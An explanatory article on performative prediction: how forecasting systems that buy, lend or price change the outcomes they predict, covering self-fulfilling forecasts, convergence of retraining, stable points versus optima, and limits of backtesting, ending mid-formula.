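# Automated decision systems that move the markets they predict

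## How acting on a forecast changes its outcome

Many companies run automated systems that forecast a quantity, such as the resale price of a house, next week's demand for a product or the chance that a borrower will default, and then act on the forecast by buying, pricing, lending or trading. The action can change the quantity. A company that buys houses because its software forecasts rising prices adds to the demand for houses, which helps push prices up. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for both prediction whose use changes the predicted outcome and the branch of theory that studies it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person apologizes by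 saying "I apologize". A forecast's own effect is the part of the outcome that comes from publishing the forecast or acting on it.

### Predictive models and how developers train them

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple model of house prices might start at $50,000 and add $2,000 for each square metre of floor. Floor area is the input, the 50,000 and the 2,000 are the parameters, and the resulting price is the prediction. To train the model, a developer collects records of past sales and measures how far each prediction is from the sale price. A computer then adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty for these errors, called the loss, as small as possible. Commercial models work the same way but have many more inputs and parameters.

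A model that fits past sales well is useful only if future sales resemble them. In statistical terms, the two must have the same distribution, which is how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs in the data. Standard training finds the best model for one distribution and assumes the distribution will be the same when the model is used. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) observes that this treats the source of the data as "impervious to any model's predictions". *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) calls the result a "static description of the world".

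The assumption that new data will follow the same distribution as the training data is often harmless. For example, a model that sorts photographs of galaxies does not affect the galaxies. The assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If a central bank raises interest rates, houses may sell for less than earlier sales would suggest. Any change in the distribution after training is called distribution shift, and a model's own effect is one of several causes.

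### Three routes from a forecast to its target

A forecast may change its outcome because people read it and believe it. Zillow, an American property website, publishes automated valuations of individual homes called Zestimates. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give these as an example of predictions that set expectations and so affect sale prices, but they do not estimate the size of the effect.

A forecast that nobody outside the company sees can still move a market if the company trades on it. For example, when a fund buys a share because its model forecasts a rise, the fund's orders push the price up.

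The last way a forecast can change its outcome is through the terms offered to one person. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss an example in which a bank's model predicts a high risk of default for certain customers, and the bank charges them higher interest, which makes default more likely. The model then underestimates the risk because it was trained on loans with other terms. They suggest that a bank could address this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. A harder problem is that customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns to score better, which weakens the link between those patterns and default.

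A single action based on a forecast can change the outcome in more than one way. When a home-buying company makes an offer, it uses its forecast to set the terms for the seller. If the seller accepts, other buyers and sellers can also see the purchase.

A forecast can have a plausible way to influence its outcome and still have little effect on it. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Rochberg (1967) defined a self-affecting prediction as one with a plausible causal chain back to the event, and deliberately did not require evidence that the chain had any effect. Rochberg cited a review of research on pre-election opinion polls, which people had long suspected of strongly affecting results. The review had found no evidence of a large net effect and some evidence of several small ones. Whether a forecast affects its own outcome enough to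 matter is an empirical question in each market.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-negating if acting on it moves the outcome away. The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the first term famous. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

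Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than the one used here. He required the belief to be false at the start and to become true through the behaviour it provokes. In markets, a forecast usually moves the outcome only part of the way towards the predicted value. A forecast that is $50,000 too high might raise the eventual price by $10,000 and still be wrong. But Merton's main worry still applies. He wrote that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, and that the result is "a reign of error". A lender who charges risky-looking borrowers more and then sees them default has this kind of evidence.

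A forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-negating without anyone trying to cheat. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. In their self-negating example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

Whether a forecast of high prices pushes prices up or down depends on who acts on it. Investors who expect a share to rise buy it, which raises the price. With farm produce, the effect is usually the opposite. Growers who expect a high price produce more, and the larger harvest lowers the price, as *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) explains in describing a set of laboratory markets. In housing, a forecast of high prices may draw in buyers within weeks, which raises prices, and lead to new construction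 only after a year or two, which lowers them.

### Morgenstern's argument and the reply of 1954

Economists took up the problem long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his postdoctoral thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that influences the outcome, and concluded that the forecast necessarily fails. He thought the difficulty applied to predictions about society in general, but not to predictions about nature.

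Working forecasters had the same worry. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Dominquez retells a story that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the summer of 1929, the charts of the Harvard Economic Service, which issued monthly reports on the economy, pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no cause for one in business conditions, and he feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself do harm.

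A forecast may change the outcome, but Morgenstern's last step, that the changed outcome must differ from the forecast, does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani examined this problem for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon examined it the same year for elections, where some voters may join the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) and others rally to the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. A trading model's secret forecast is therefore effectively public once orders based on it go out, because those orders can move prices.

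The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let P be the forecast of a house price in thousands of dollars, and let R(P) be the price that results after the forecast is published. Suppose prices always lie between 0 and 1,000. The proof uses the gap R(P) − P.

- If the forecast is 0, the gap cannot be negative, because no price is below 0.
- If the forecast is 1,000, the gap cannot be positive, because no price is above 1,000.
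- If R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the gap has no jumps either. On its way from zero or above to zero or below, it must equal zero somewhere.

At that point R(P) = P, so the published forecast comes true. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a point exists. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the three economists needed a deeper result, Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

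The proof depends on the price changing continuously with the forecast. Suppose that builders start a large project if the published forecast is 300 or more, which leaves the price at 280, and otherwise build nothing, which leaves it at 320. A forecast below 300 is then too low and a forecast of 300 or above is too high, so no correct forecast exists. Automated systems often follow such threshold rules, for example "lend if the predicted risk is below 5%". But when many builders or borrowers have different thresholds, their combined response tends to be nearly smooth.

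Grunberg and Modigliani's refutation of Morgenstern is also more modest than it might sound. They concluded, in a passage Rochberg reprints, that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is, but they wrote that their argument "has nothing to say" about whether private prediction is possible. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds a practical objection. To find the right number, the forecaster must know the whole response R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist but the forecaster may never learn what it is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, went further and showed that once the economy itself is uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

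In one respect, public forecasting is easier in Palacio-Vera's analysis than in the 1954 papers. If everyone in a group copies what they expect the others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and everyone believes the forecaster, then a public forecast can be correct even where no private one could be, because the forecast itself determines what people will do. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the forecaster understood the situation beforehand.

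### Why a correct forecast can be out of reach

A forecaster who does not know R can try to find the correct number by publishing a forecast, observing the outcome, using that outcome as the next forecast, and repeating. This method is the simplest version of retraining, which means fitting a model again on data gathered while the previous model was in use. Whether this method works depends on the response slope, b, which is how much the outcome changes per unit change in the forecast.

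Take prices in thousands of dollars again, and let

outcome = 240 + 0.2 × forecast.

Suppose the price equals 240 plus 0.2 times the forecast, so raising the forecast by 10 raises the price by 2. The correct forecast is 300, since 240 + 60 = 300. A forecaster who starts at 250 sees a price of 290. If the forecaster uses each price as the next forecast, 290 gives 298, and 298 gives 299.6. The forecast's distance from 300 shrinks from 50 to 10, 2 and then 0.4, and the forecasts settle at 300.

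Now let

outcome = 750 − 1.5 × forecast.

A forecast of 300 is again correct here, since 750 − 450 = 300. But a forecaster who starts at 310, much closer than before, sees a price of 285. Forecasting 285 gives 322.5, and forecasting 322.5 gives 266.25. Each correction overshoots 300 by more than the last, so the forecasts never settle.

A line of algebra covers both cases. If P* is the correct forecast and the response is a straight line, then

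outcome − P* = b × (forecast − P*).

Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from P* by the slope b, so the distance shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows if b is below −1 or above 1. If b is negative, the forecasts alternate above and below P*, and at exactly −1 they repeat the same two values forever. Self-fulfilling forecasts, where b is positive, stay on one side of P* but still move away from it if b is above 1. With outcome = −150 + 1.5 × forecast, a forecast of 300 is again correct, but a forecast of 310 leads to 315, 322.5 and 333.75.

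Whether forecasts converge depends on how the forecaster updates them as well as on the slope. Suppose the second market responds as before, but the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the observed price. After a forecast of 310 and a price of 285, the next forecast is 297.5. That produces a price of 303.75, so the following forecast is 300.625, and later forecasts continue to approach 300.

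Economists call the falling-price case the cobweb or hog cycle, after farmers who decide how many pigs to raise based on today's price. In *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003) put 108 participants into markets of six and paid them for accurate forecasts of the next price over 50 rounds, without telling them that their own forecasts determined it. Near the correct forecast, the slope was −0.87 in some markets, −1.96 in others and −7.75 in the rest. Prices stayed close to the correct price at the mildest slope and swung widely around it at the two steeper ones. The swings did not grow without limit as in the straight-line example, because supply in the experiment levelled off at extreme forecasts. Prices still averaged close to the correct price, and the swings followed no pattern that a participant could easily have exploited.

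When real people make the forecasts, a slope below one in size doesn't guarantee that prices will settle at the correct forecast either. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, sets out the price rules of a later experiment by some of the same economists, with slopes of −20/21 in one market and +20/21 in the other. The correct forecast was 60 in both. Prices in the falling-response market soon reached it, while prices in the rising-response market fluctuated widely and stayed away from 60 for long periods. This is probably partly because people extrapolate trends instead of repeating the last price. They also have little reason to stop in the rising-response market, because an average forecast of 70 produces a price of about 69.5, so forecasters who are ten units from the correct value see an error of only about half a unit.

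## When repeated retraining settles, and on what

The forecasts in the previous section were single numbers, such as the price in one market. A company's model makes a different forecast for every house or borrower, and retraining can change all of its parameters at once. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) extended the older economic theory to such models. It founded the machine learning branch of the subject and supplied most of its vocabulary.

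### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears after a company deploys a model with parameters θ. The distribution map is the rule that links each θ to its D(θ). For example, a home-buying company whose model values houses generously may attract different sellers and push up prices. If the company has no influence on the market, D(θ) is the same for every θ, as standard training assumes.

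The performative risk of a model, PR(θ), is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this definition. Changing them alters both the predictions and the data, so a developer can't find the model with the lowest performative risk just by fitting existing records.

A company might aim for either a stable point or a performative optimum. A stable point is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A developer can check whether a model is a stable point by comparing it with the other models on one set of data, collected while that model was in use. Checking for an optimum requires knowing how each model would do on the data that it would itself produce.

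### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. An input X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts the chance of heads as 0.5 + θX. The actual chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the effect of X alone, and ε is the response slope, called b in the previous section. Let both be 0.2. When X is +1,

forecast = 0.5 + θ

actual chance = 0.7 + 0.2θ.

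The case X = −1 is a mirror image with the same loss. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its average has two parts:

average loss = (forecast − actual chance)² + actual chance × (1 − actual chance).

The first part comes from getting the chance wrong. The second comes from the luck of the toss, which no forecast can remove. This second part is largest when the chance is 0.5 and shrinks as the coin becomes more predictable.

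A developer who ignores feedback fits the model to tosses made before any forecast influenced the coin. Heads then came up 70% of the time when X was +1, so the best fit is θ = 0.2, with an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Once the model is in use, that chance rises to 0.74 and the loss becomes 0.04² + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.194. The loss falls because the forecast has made the coin more predictable, so a team that watched only the loss would see an improvement even though the forecast is now wrong by four percentage points.

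Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. The sequence settles at θ = 0.25, the solution of θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, where the forecast equals the actual chance. Both are then 0.75, and the risk is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

To find the optimum, put the forecast and the actual chance into the formula for the loss and simplify:

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

This curve is lowest where its slope, −0.4 + 1.2θ, is zero. That gives θ = 1/3 and a risk of about 0.183.

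| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

In general, the three models are μ, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε). If the coin is self-negating, with ε = −0.2, they are 0.2, 0.167 and 0.143, so the optimum is the smallest of the three.

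The stable point's forecasts exactly match the frequencies in its own data, and no other θ fits those tosses better. If the developer tests θ = 1/3 on the same tosses, its loss will be 0.194, compared with 0.1875 for the stable point, and the developer will reject it. But deploying θ = 1/3 would change the coin, and its loss would fall to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

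The optimum looks faulty because it overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points on its own data. Retraining would correct this by moving θ to 0.267. The new model's loss would be 0.179 on the existing tosses but 0.186 after deployment, which is higher than before the correction. The optimum's advantage comes from making the coin easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, and retraining undoes part of that effect.

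### The retraining theorem

In the coin example, each round of retraining cut the distance to the stable point by four-fifths. Perdomo and colleagues proved that something similar happens whenever three conditions hold.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters. As the parameters move away from their best values, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and γ is the least curvature it has anywhere. A steep bowl has a clear lowest point, which a small change in the data cannot move far.
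- The loss is β-smooth in the data. Training uses the slope of the loss to decide which way to change the parameters, and changing a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β.
- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance: if each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

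If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two deployed models, A and B, a distance d apart. Retraining on the data from each produces A′ and B′ respectively, which are a distance r apart.

1. The data from A and the data from B are at most εd apart.
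2. B′ is the best fit to B's data, so the slope of the average loss at B′ is zero on those data. On A's data, the slope at B′ can therefore be at most β × εd.
3. A′ is the best fit to A's data, and B′ is a distance r from it. Because the bowl has curvature of at least γ, the slope at B′ on A's data is at least γr.
4. So γr is at most εβd, and r is at most (εβ/γ)d.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. Taking B to be that model gives the rate at which repeated retraining converges to it.

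For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ is 0.2, the factor by which the distance shrank each round. At that rate, three rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. If the factor is 0.9, the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after 44 rounds, which is 11 years for a company that retrains every quarter. The market may well change for other reasons in that time.

### What happens when a condition fails

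Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when feedback is very weak. In their example, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is proportional to y × θ. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the best fit is θ = −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the best fit becomes θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. This happens because the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other.

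If ε is too large, each correction can overshoot by more than the last, as in the market with a slope of −1.5 in the previous section. If the distribution map has jumps, a stable point may not exist. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when θ is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Threshold rules can cause such jumps in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the level of predicted risk that triggers extra help.

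A company can raise γ by adding a penalty for large parameters, which helps retraining converge but worsens the fit to the data. Large neural networks are a harder case because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work in which Mofakhami and colleagues measure sensitivity to changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Retraining then converges even if the loss is not convex in the parameters. This measure also suits markets, where buyers and borrowers see offers and prices but not the parameters behind them.

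### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. In the coin example, if θ must lie between 0 and 0.5 so that forecasts stay between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. So when feedback is weak and the loss is suitable, retraining gets a company close to the best model.

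When feedback is strong, the point where retraining settles can be far from the optimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave this as their reason for seeking the optimum directly. In the coin example, let μ be 0.05 and ε be 0.8, again with θ between 0 and 0.5. Retraining still converges, because ε is below 1, and it settles at θ = 0.25 with a risk of 0.1875. But the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.1θ − 0.6θ², which falls as θ rises to 0.5. At θ = 0.5, the model forecasts heads with certainty when X is +1, heads comes up 95% of the time, and the risk is 0.05. Retraining never settles on this model, because at every θ above 0.25 the forecasts are too extreme for the data they produce.

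### Markets with memory

Under the distribution map, deploying a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of what came before. But this quarter's house prices depend partly on last quarter's. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) replaced the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution.

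In their main example,

next outcome = 1 + ε × last outcome + ε × forecast.

With squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the original theorem would allow any ε below 1. But retraining sets each forecast equal to the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one, and the sequence converges only if ε is below a half. Starting from 1, an ε of 0.4 gives 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, approaching 5. An ε of 0.6 gives 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, growing without limit. In general, Brown and colleagues require ε to be below 1/(1 + β/γ), which is stricter than γ/β.

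Memory makes the effect of a forecast build up over time. If ε is 0.6 and a company raises its forecast by one unit and keeps it there, the outcome rises by 0.6 in the first period but by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 in the long run. An analyst who measured only the first period would find a slope below 1 and wrongly conclude that retraining would settle.

People may also take different amounts of time to react. In slides from a 2021 talk, Brown and colleagues describe a simulation based on data from about 18,000 loan applicants, divided into three groups. One group responded to the bank's current model, another to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the model from two rounds earlier. The fastest group gained more from adapting than the others until retraining settled, after which all three groups had equal results.

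A lender could instead keep each model in place until applicants have adjusted to it before retraining. This takes fewer rounds of retraining but about as many rounds of deployment. It can't help in the example with ε = 0.6, which has no stable point. It can also be very slow. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new lending model.

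A company currently has no easy way to check whether it meets the theorem's conditions. It can work out β and γ because it chooses its own loss function, but the sensitivity ε depends on the market, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that there is no clear way to measure it. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a real distribution map by deploying different models and recording the results.

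### Markets with several firms

The original framework also has only one company making predictions. In a market, several firms may retrain on data that all of them have influenced. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang et al., 2022) studies this case for competing firms and gives conditions under which they reach a stable point by retraining simultaneously.

These conditions can fail even when each firm has only a weak effect. Suppose six firms forecast the same price, and each firm's forecast moves the price with a slope of 0.2. A single firm retraining alone would settle quickly. But if all six use the last price as their next forecast, their combined slope is 1.2, and the price moves further from equilibrium each round. A firm could not foresee this from its own effect, even if it measured that effect correctly. Adding firms does not raise the combined slope if they divide the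 influence that one firm had before, in which case it stays at 0.2.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several learners that predict the same outcome. They proved that in some settings the learners reach a state that is both stable and optimal. But when the learners update their models too aggressively, the system can become unstable and then chaotic, meaning that it moves irregularly even though its rules are fixed, and tiny differences at the start soon lead to completely different paths. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that competing forecasters can produce chaos, but not how often real forecasters do.

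### Searching for the optimum

A company that wants the performative optimum has to learn how the market responds, but it can observe D(θ) only for models it has deployed. Researchers have tried several ways around this limit.

The most direct way to find the optimum is to assume a simple form for the response and estimate it. Miller and colleagues studied cases where deploying a model shifts the data in proportion to the model's parameters. They proposed estimating the shift first and then using it to calculate the optimum. In the coin example, a developer could deploy θ = 0.1 and then θ = 0.3. When X is +1, heads would come up 72% of the time under the first and 76% under the second. From these rates the developer can work out that ε and μ are both 0.2, and then calculate the optimum of 1/3 without deploying it.

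Other methods change a deployed model slightly, check whether its performative risk falls, and adjust the model in the direction that lowers the risk. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Izzo and colleagues explored this approach, and also modelled the data as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the deployed model. These small steps reliably reach the optimum only if the performative risk is bowl-shaped. Miller and colleagues found conditions that guarantee this shape, and they require more than a bowl-shaped loss.

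Jagadeesan and colleagues treated the general search as a bandit problem, in which a player learns the payoffs of many options by trying them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, their method uses the fact that each deployment provides a dataset as well as a score. The developer can test any other model on that dataset, and if the model's parameters are a distance d from those of the deployed model, its true performative risk is within Lεd of the test result. Suppose the developer has deployed the coin's stable point, with a risk of 0.1875, and knows that L is 1 and ε is 0.2. The model θ = 0 scores 0.25 on these data, so its true risk is at least 0.20 and the developer can rule it out without deploying it. The model θ = 1/3 scores 0.194, so it is worth trying because its true risk could be as low as 0.178.

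This method needs no assumption about the form of the response, but it can be extremely slow. In the guarantee's worst case, halving the average shortfall from the optimum takes about 8 times as many deployments for a model with one parameter, and about 4,000 times as many for a model with ten. Lin and Zrnic showed that a simplified model of the response can do better when data are scarce, even if it is somewhat wrong. Its statistical error shrinks much faster as data accumulate, but the error from the wrong assumption remains. This trade-off favours simple models in markets, where each trial may take months and a bad one costs money.

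### Mixing several models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has removed many of the conditions for stability by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. In the previous section's example of builders, a forecast of 300 or more leads to a price of 280 and a lower forecast leads to a price of 320, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 300 or a number just below it, the average forecast and the average price are both about 300, although each individual forecast misses by about 20.

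In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) turned this idea into a general method. When forecasts affect outcomes but not the inputs, a forecaster can always find forecasts that are accurate on average, both overall and within many groups of cases at once. The method needs only modest data and computing, and it works even when outcomes respond to forecasts in jumps. The 1954 proofs required a continuous response and did not show how to find the correct forecast.

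Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Randomly choosing between 50% and a number just above it gives forecasts that are right on average and stable, but their squared loss is about 0.25, nearly the worst possible here. If the forecast were always 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the loss would be only 0.01.

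Farina and Perdomo extended stability to cases where the model changes the inputs as well as the outcomes, where the response has memory, and where several firms are learning. They proved that, for any distribution map, a random mixture of models is close to stable if the models come from a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They also report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model, rather than a mixture, is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is above 1. Nobody knows a fast general method for PPAD-hard problems, which include finding equilibria in games.

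The theorem bears on developers' choice of how much old data to keep. In the example where the outcome is 1 if θ is below a half and 0 otherwise, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the model jump between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes is a no-regret method for squared loss. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and the models cluster around a half. A team that discards old data to keep up with a changing market may therefore worsen the feedback from its own model.

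### Learning from data the model has changed

Most of this theory assumes that the company sees the whole population it affects. In practice, a company might test a pricing model in one city before using it nationally. Rodemann, Fisher-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked how well a model will work on the whole population after retraining on a sample that has already reacted to it. In the worst case, the sample makes the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the launch fails despite an encouraging test. Their guarantees weaken as a larger share of the sample reacts. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

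Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of the problem with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigned people to job training. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss in the population would exceed its loss in the sample by no more than 0.302. The reactions accounted for 0.29 of that limit, and the limited size of the sample for only 0.012. The limit is large, since a forecaster who gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693 on the same scale. But it describes the worst case, and the real gap could be much smaller.

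A larger sample would barely reduce that limit if the same share of people reacted. When feedback is strong, Rodemann and colleagues get their tightest guarantee from the original model, trained before anyone had reacted to it. They recommend using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond.

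## Why past data cannot show a system's own effect

Companies usually test a forecasting model on past records before they use it, which traders call backtesting. If the company was not acting on the model's forecasts when the records were made, the records are passive data, and the test measures how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. But the company needs to know how accurate the model will be once it buys, lends or sets prices based on the forecasts. Adding more passive data improves the estimate of the first kind of accuracy but not the second.

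### A forecast of a 2% rise

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proved that passive data cannot reveal accuracy in use. The proof describes a market with one equation:

outcome = baseline + b × action + noise.

The baseline is the average outcome expected from the available information if the company did nothing. The action might be how much of a share the company buys. Here the response slope b is per unit of action, and the noise averages zero.

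Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise by 2%, and that this is exactly right if the company stays out of the market. The company buys two units. Leaving out the noise, three possible markets look like this:

| Response slope b | Rise in past data | Rise after buying two units | Forecast error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | None |
| −0.5 | 2% | 1% | One point too high |
| +0.5 | 2% | 3% | One point too low |

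The slope is positive if the purchase adds to the rise. It can be negative if the company's buying raises the price it pays, leaving less of the rise still to come.

In passive data the action is always zero, so b × action is zero whatever b is. The three markets therefore produce identical records, so no statistical method can distinguish them, however many years of data it uses. Their records differ only once the company trades. For a forecast that matches the baseline, trading increases the average squared error by b² times the average squared action. The increase is 0 in the first market and 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the other two.

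The theorem doesn't show that b is large in any real market. Schmitt's paper uses no market data, and its charts are calculated from the equations. It also proves that crowding can reverse the ranking of two models, so that the one that is more accurate on past data is less accurate in use.

### When a test on past data is good enough

If the company's actions barely move the outcome, accuracy on past data is a good guide to accuracy in use. Schmitt makes this precise with a bound:

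difference in average loss ≤ L × average of (κ × size of action).

As in the previous section, L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outcome. κ (kappa) is the most that a one-unit change in the action can move the distribution of outcomes, measured in earth mover's distance.

Suppose the loss is the size of the error in percentage points, so that L is 1, and each $1 million of buying moves a share's price by at most 0.01 points. The loss in use can then differ from the loss on past data by at most 0.02 points for a company that buys $2 million at a time, and by at most 2 points for one that buys $200 million at a time. The second limit is as large as the forecast rise in the example above.

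The bound does not include the number of parameters in the model. A one-line rule that directs much of the money in a market may be less safe to test on past data than a neural network with millions of parameters that directs little of it. Complexity can still matter indirectly, for example if a complex model leads its owner to trade more aggressively.

The bound is hard to use in practice because κ cannot be estimated from passive data either. A company has to get it from experiments or from evidence about similar trades. A high bound does not show that the model will do badly, because the bound is only a ceiling.

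### When the old model always made the same forecast

A company that has used a model for years has records of what happened when it acted, but it may not be able to work out b from them either. Suppose a website values homes at $2,500 per square metre, and homes sell for that much on average. Buyers may be ignoring the website and paying $2,500 on their own judgement, in which case b is 0. They may think a square metre is worth $2,000 and add 0.2 times the website's figure, which also gives $2,500, and then b is 0.2. Or they may copy the website, in which case b is 1. If the website raised its figure to $3,000, homes would sell for $2,500, $2,600 or $3,000 respectively, but the existing records fit all three explanations.

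Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this problem arises whenever the inputs fully determine the forecast, unless the analyst can make further assumptions about how outcomes are produced. Adding the old forecasts as an input to a new model can even make that model worse. In a simulation based on US census data, a model trained this way attributed the inputs' entire effect to the old forecasts, and then failed when those forecasts were replaced with different ones.

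The same paper gives three conditions under which records that include the forecasts do reveal their effect:

- The old forecasts were partly random. Similar cases then received different forecasts, and an analyst can compare their outcomes. This tells the company about a new model only if the old system could have made the new model's forecasts for the same cases.
- The old model was more complex than the direct relationship between inputs and outcomes. For example, suppose that without any forecasts, prices would rise in a straight line with floor area, but the forecasts follow a curve. Any curve in the prices must then come from the forecasts, and if it is one-fifth as strong, b is 0.2.
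- The forecasts took only a few values, such as "low risk" and "high risk", while the inputs varied continuously. Applicants with estimated risks of 4.9% and 5.1% are nearly identical, so if a lender treats them differently because its threshold is 5%, a jump in defaults at the threshold is the effect of that treatment.

Complexity and thresholds reveal the system's whole effect only if that effect adds to the effect of the inputs and doesn't depend on them. Otherwise, a threshold at 5% shows what happens to applicants near 5%, but not to those at 20%. A threshold can also mislead if applicants know where it is and adjust their figures to get past it. The complexity condition is harder to trust because the analyst must already know that the direct relationship between inputs and outcomes is simple, and cannot confirm this from the records.

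All three conditions also require that the company saved its forecasts, which few public datasets include. They assume that forecasts don't change the inputs and that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome.

### Randomising forecasts and actions

The most reliable way to measure a system's own effect is to vary its forecasts or actions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes doing this before training a model. Each case gets a yes or no prediction by coin toss, the company acts on it, and a statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. Without the coin toss, the comparison would be misleading, because borrowers whom a model labels risky would default more often whatever the lender did.

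Their formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²),

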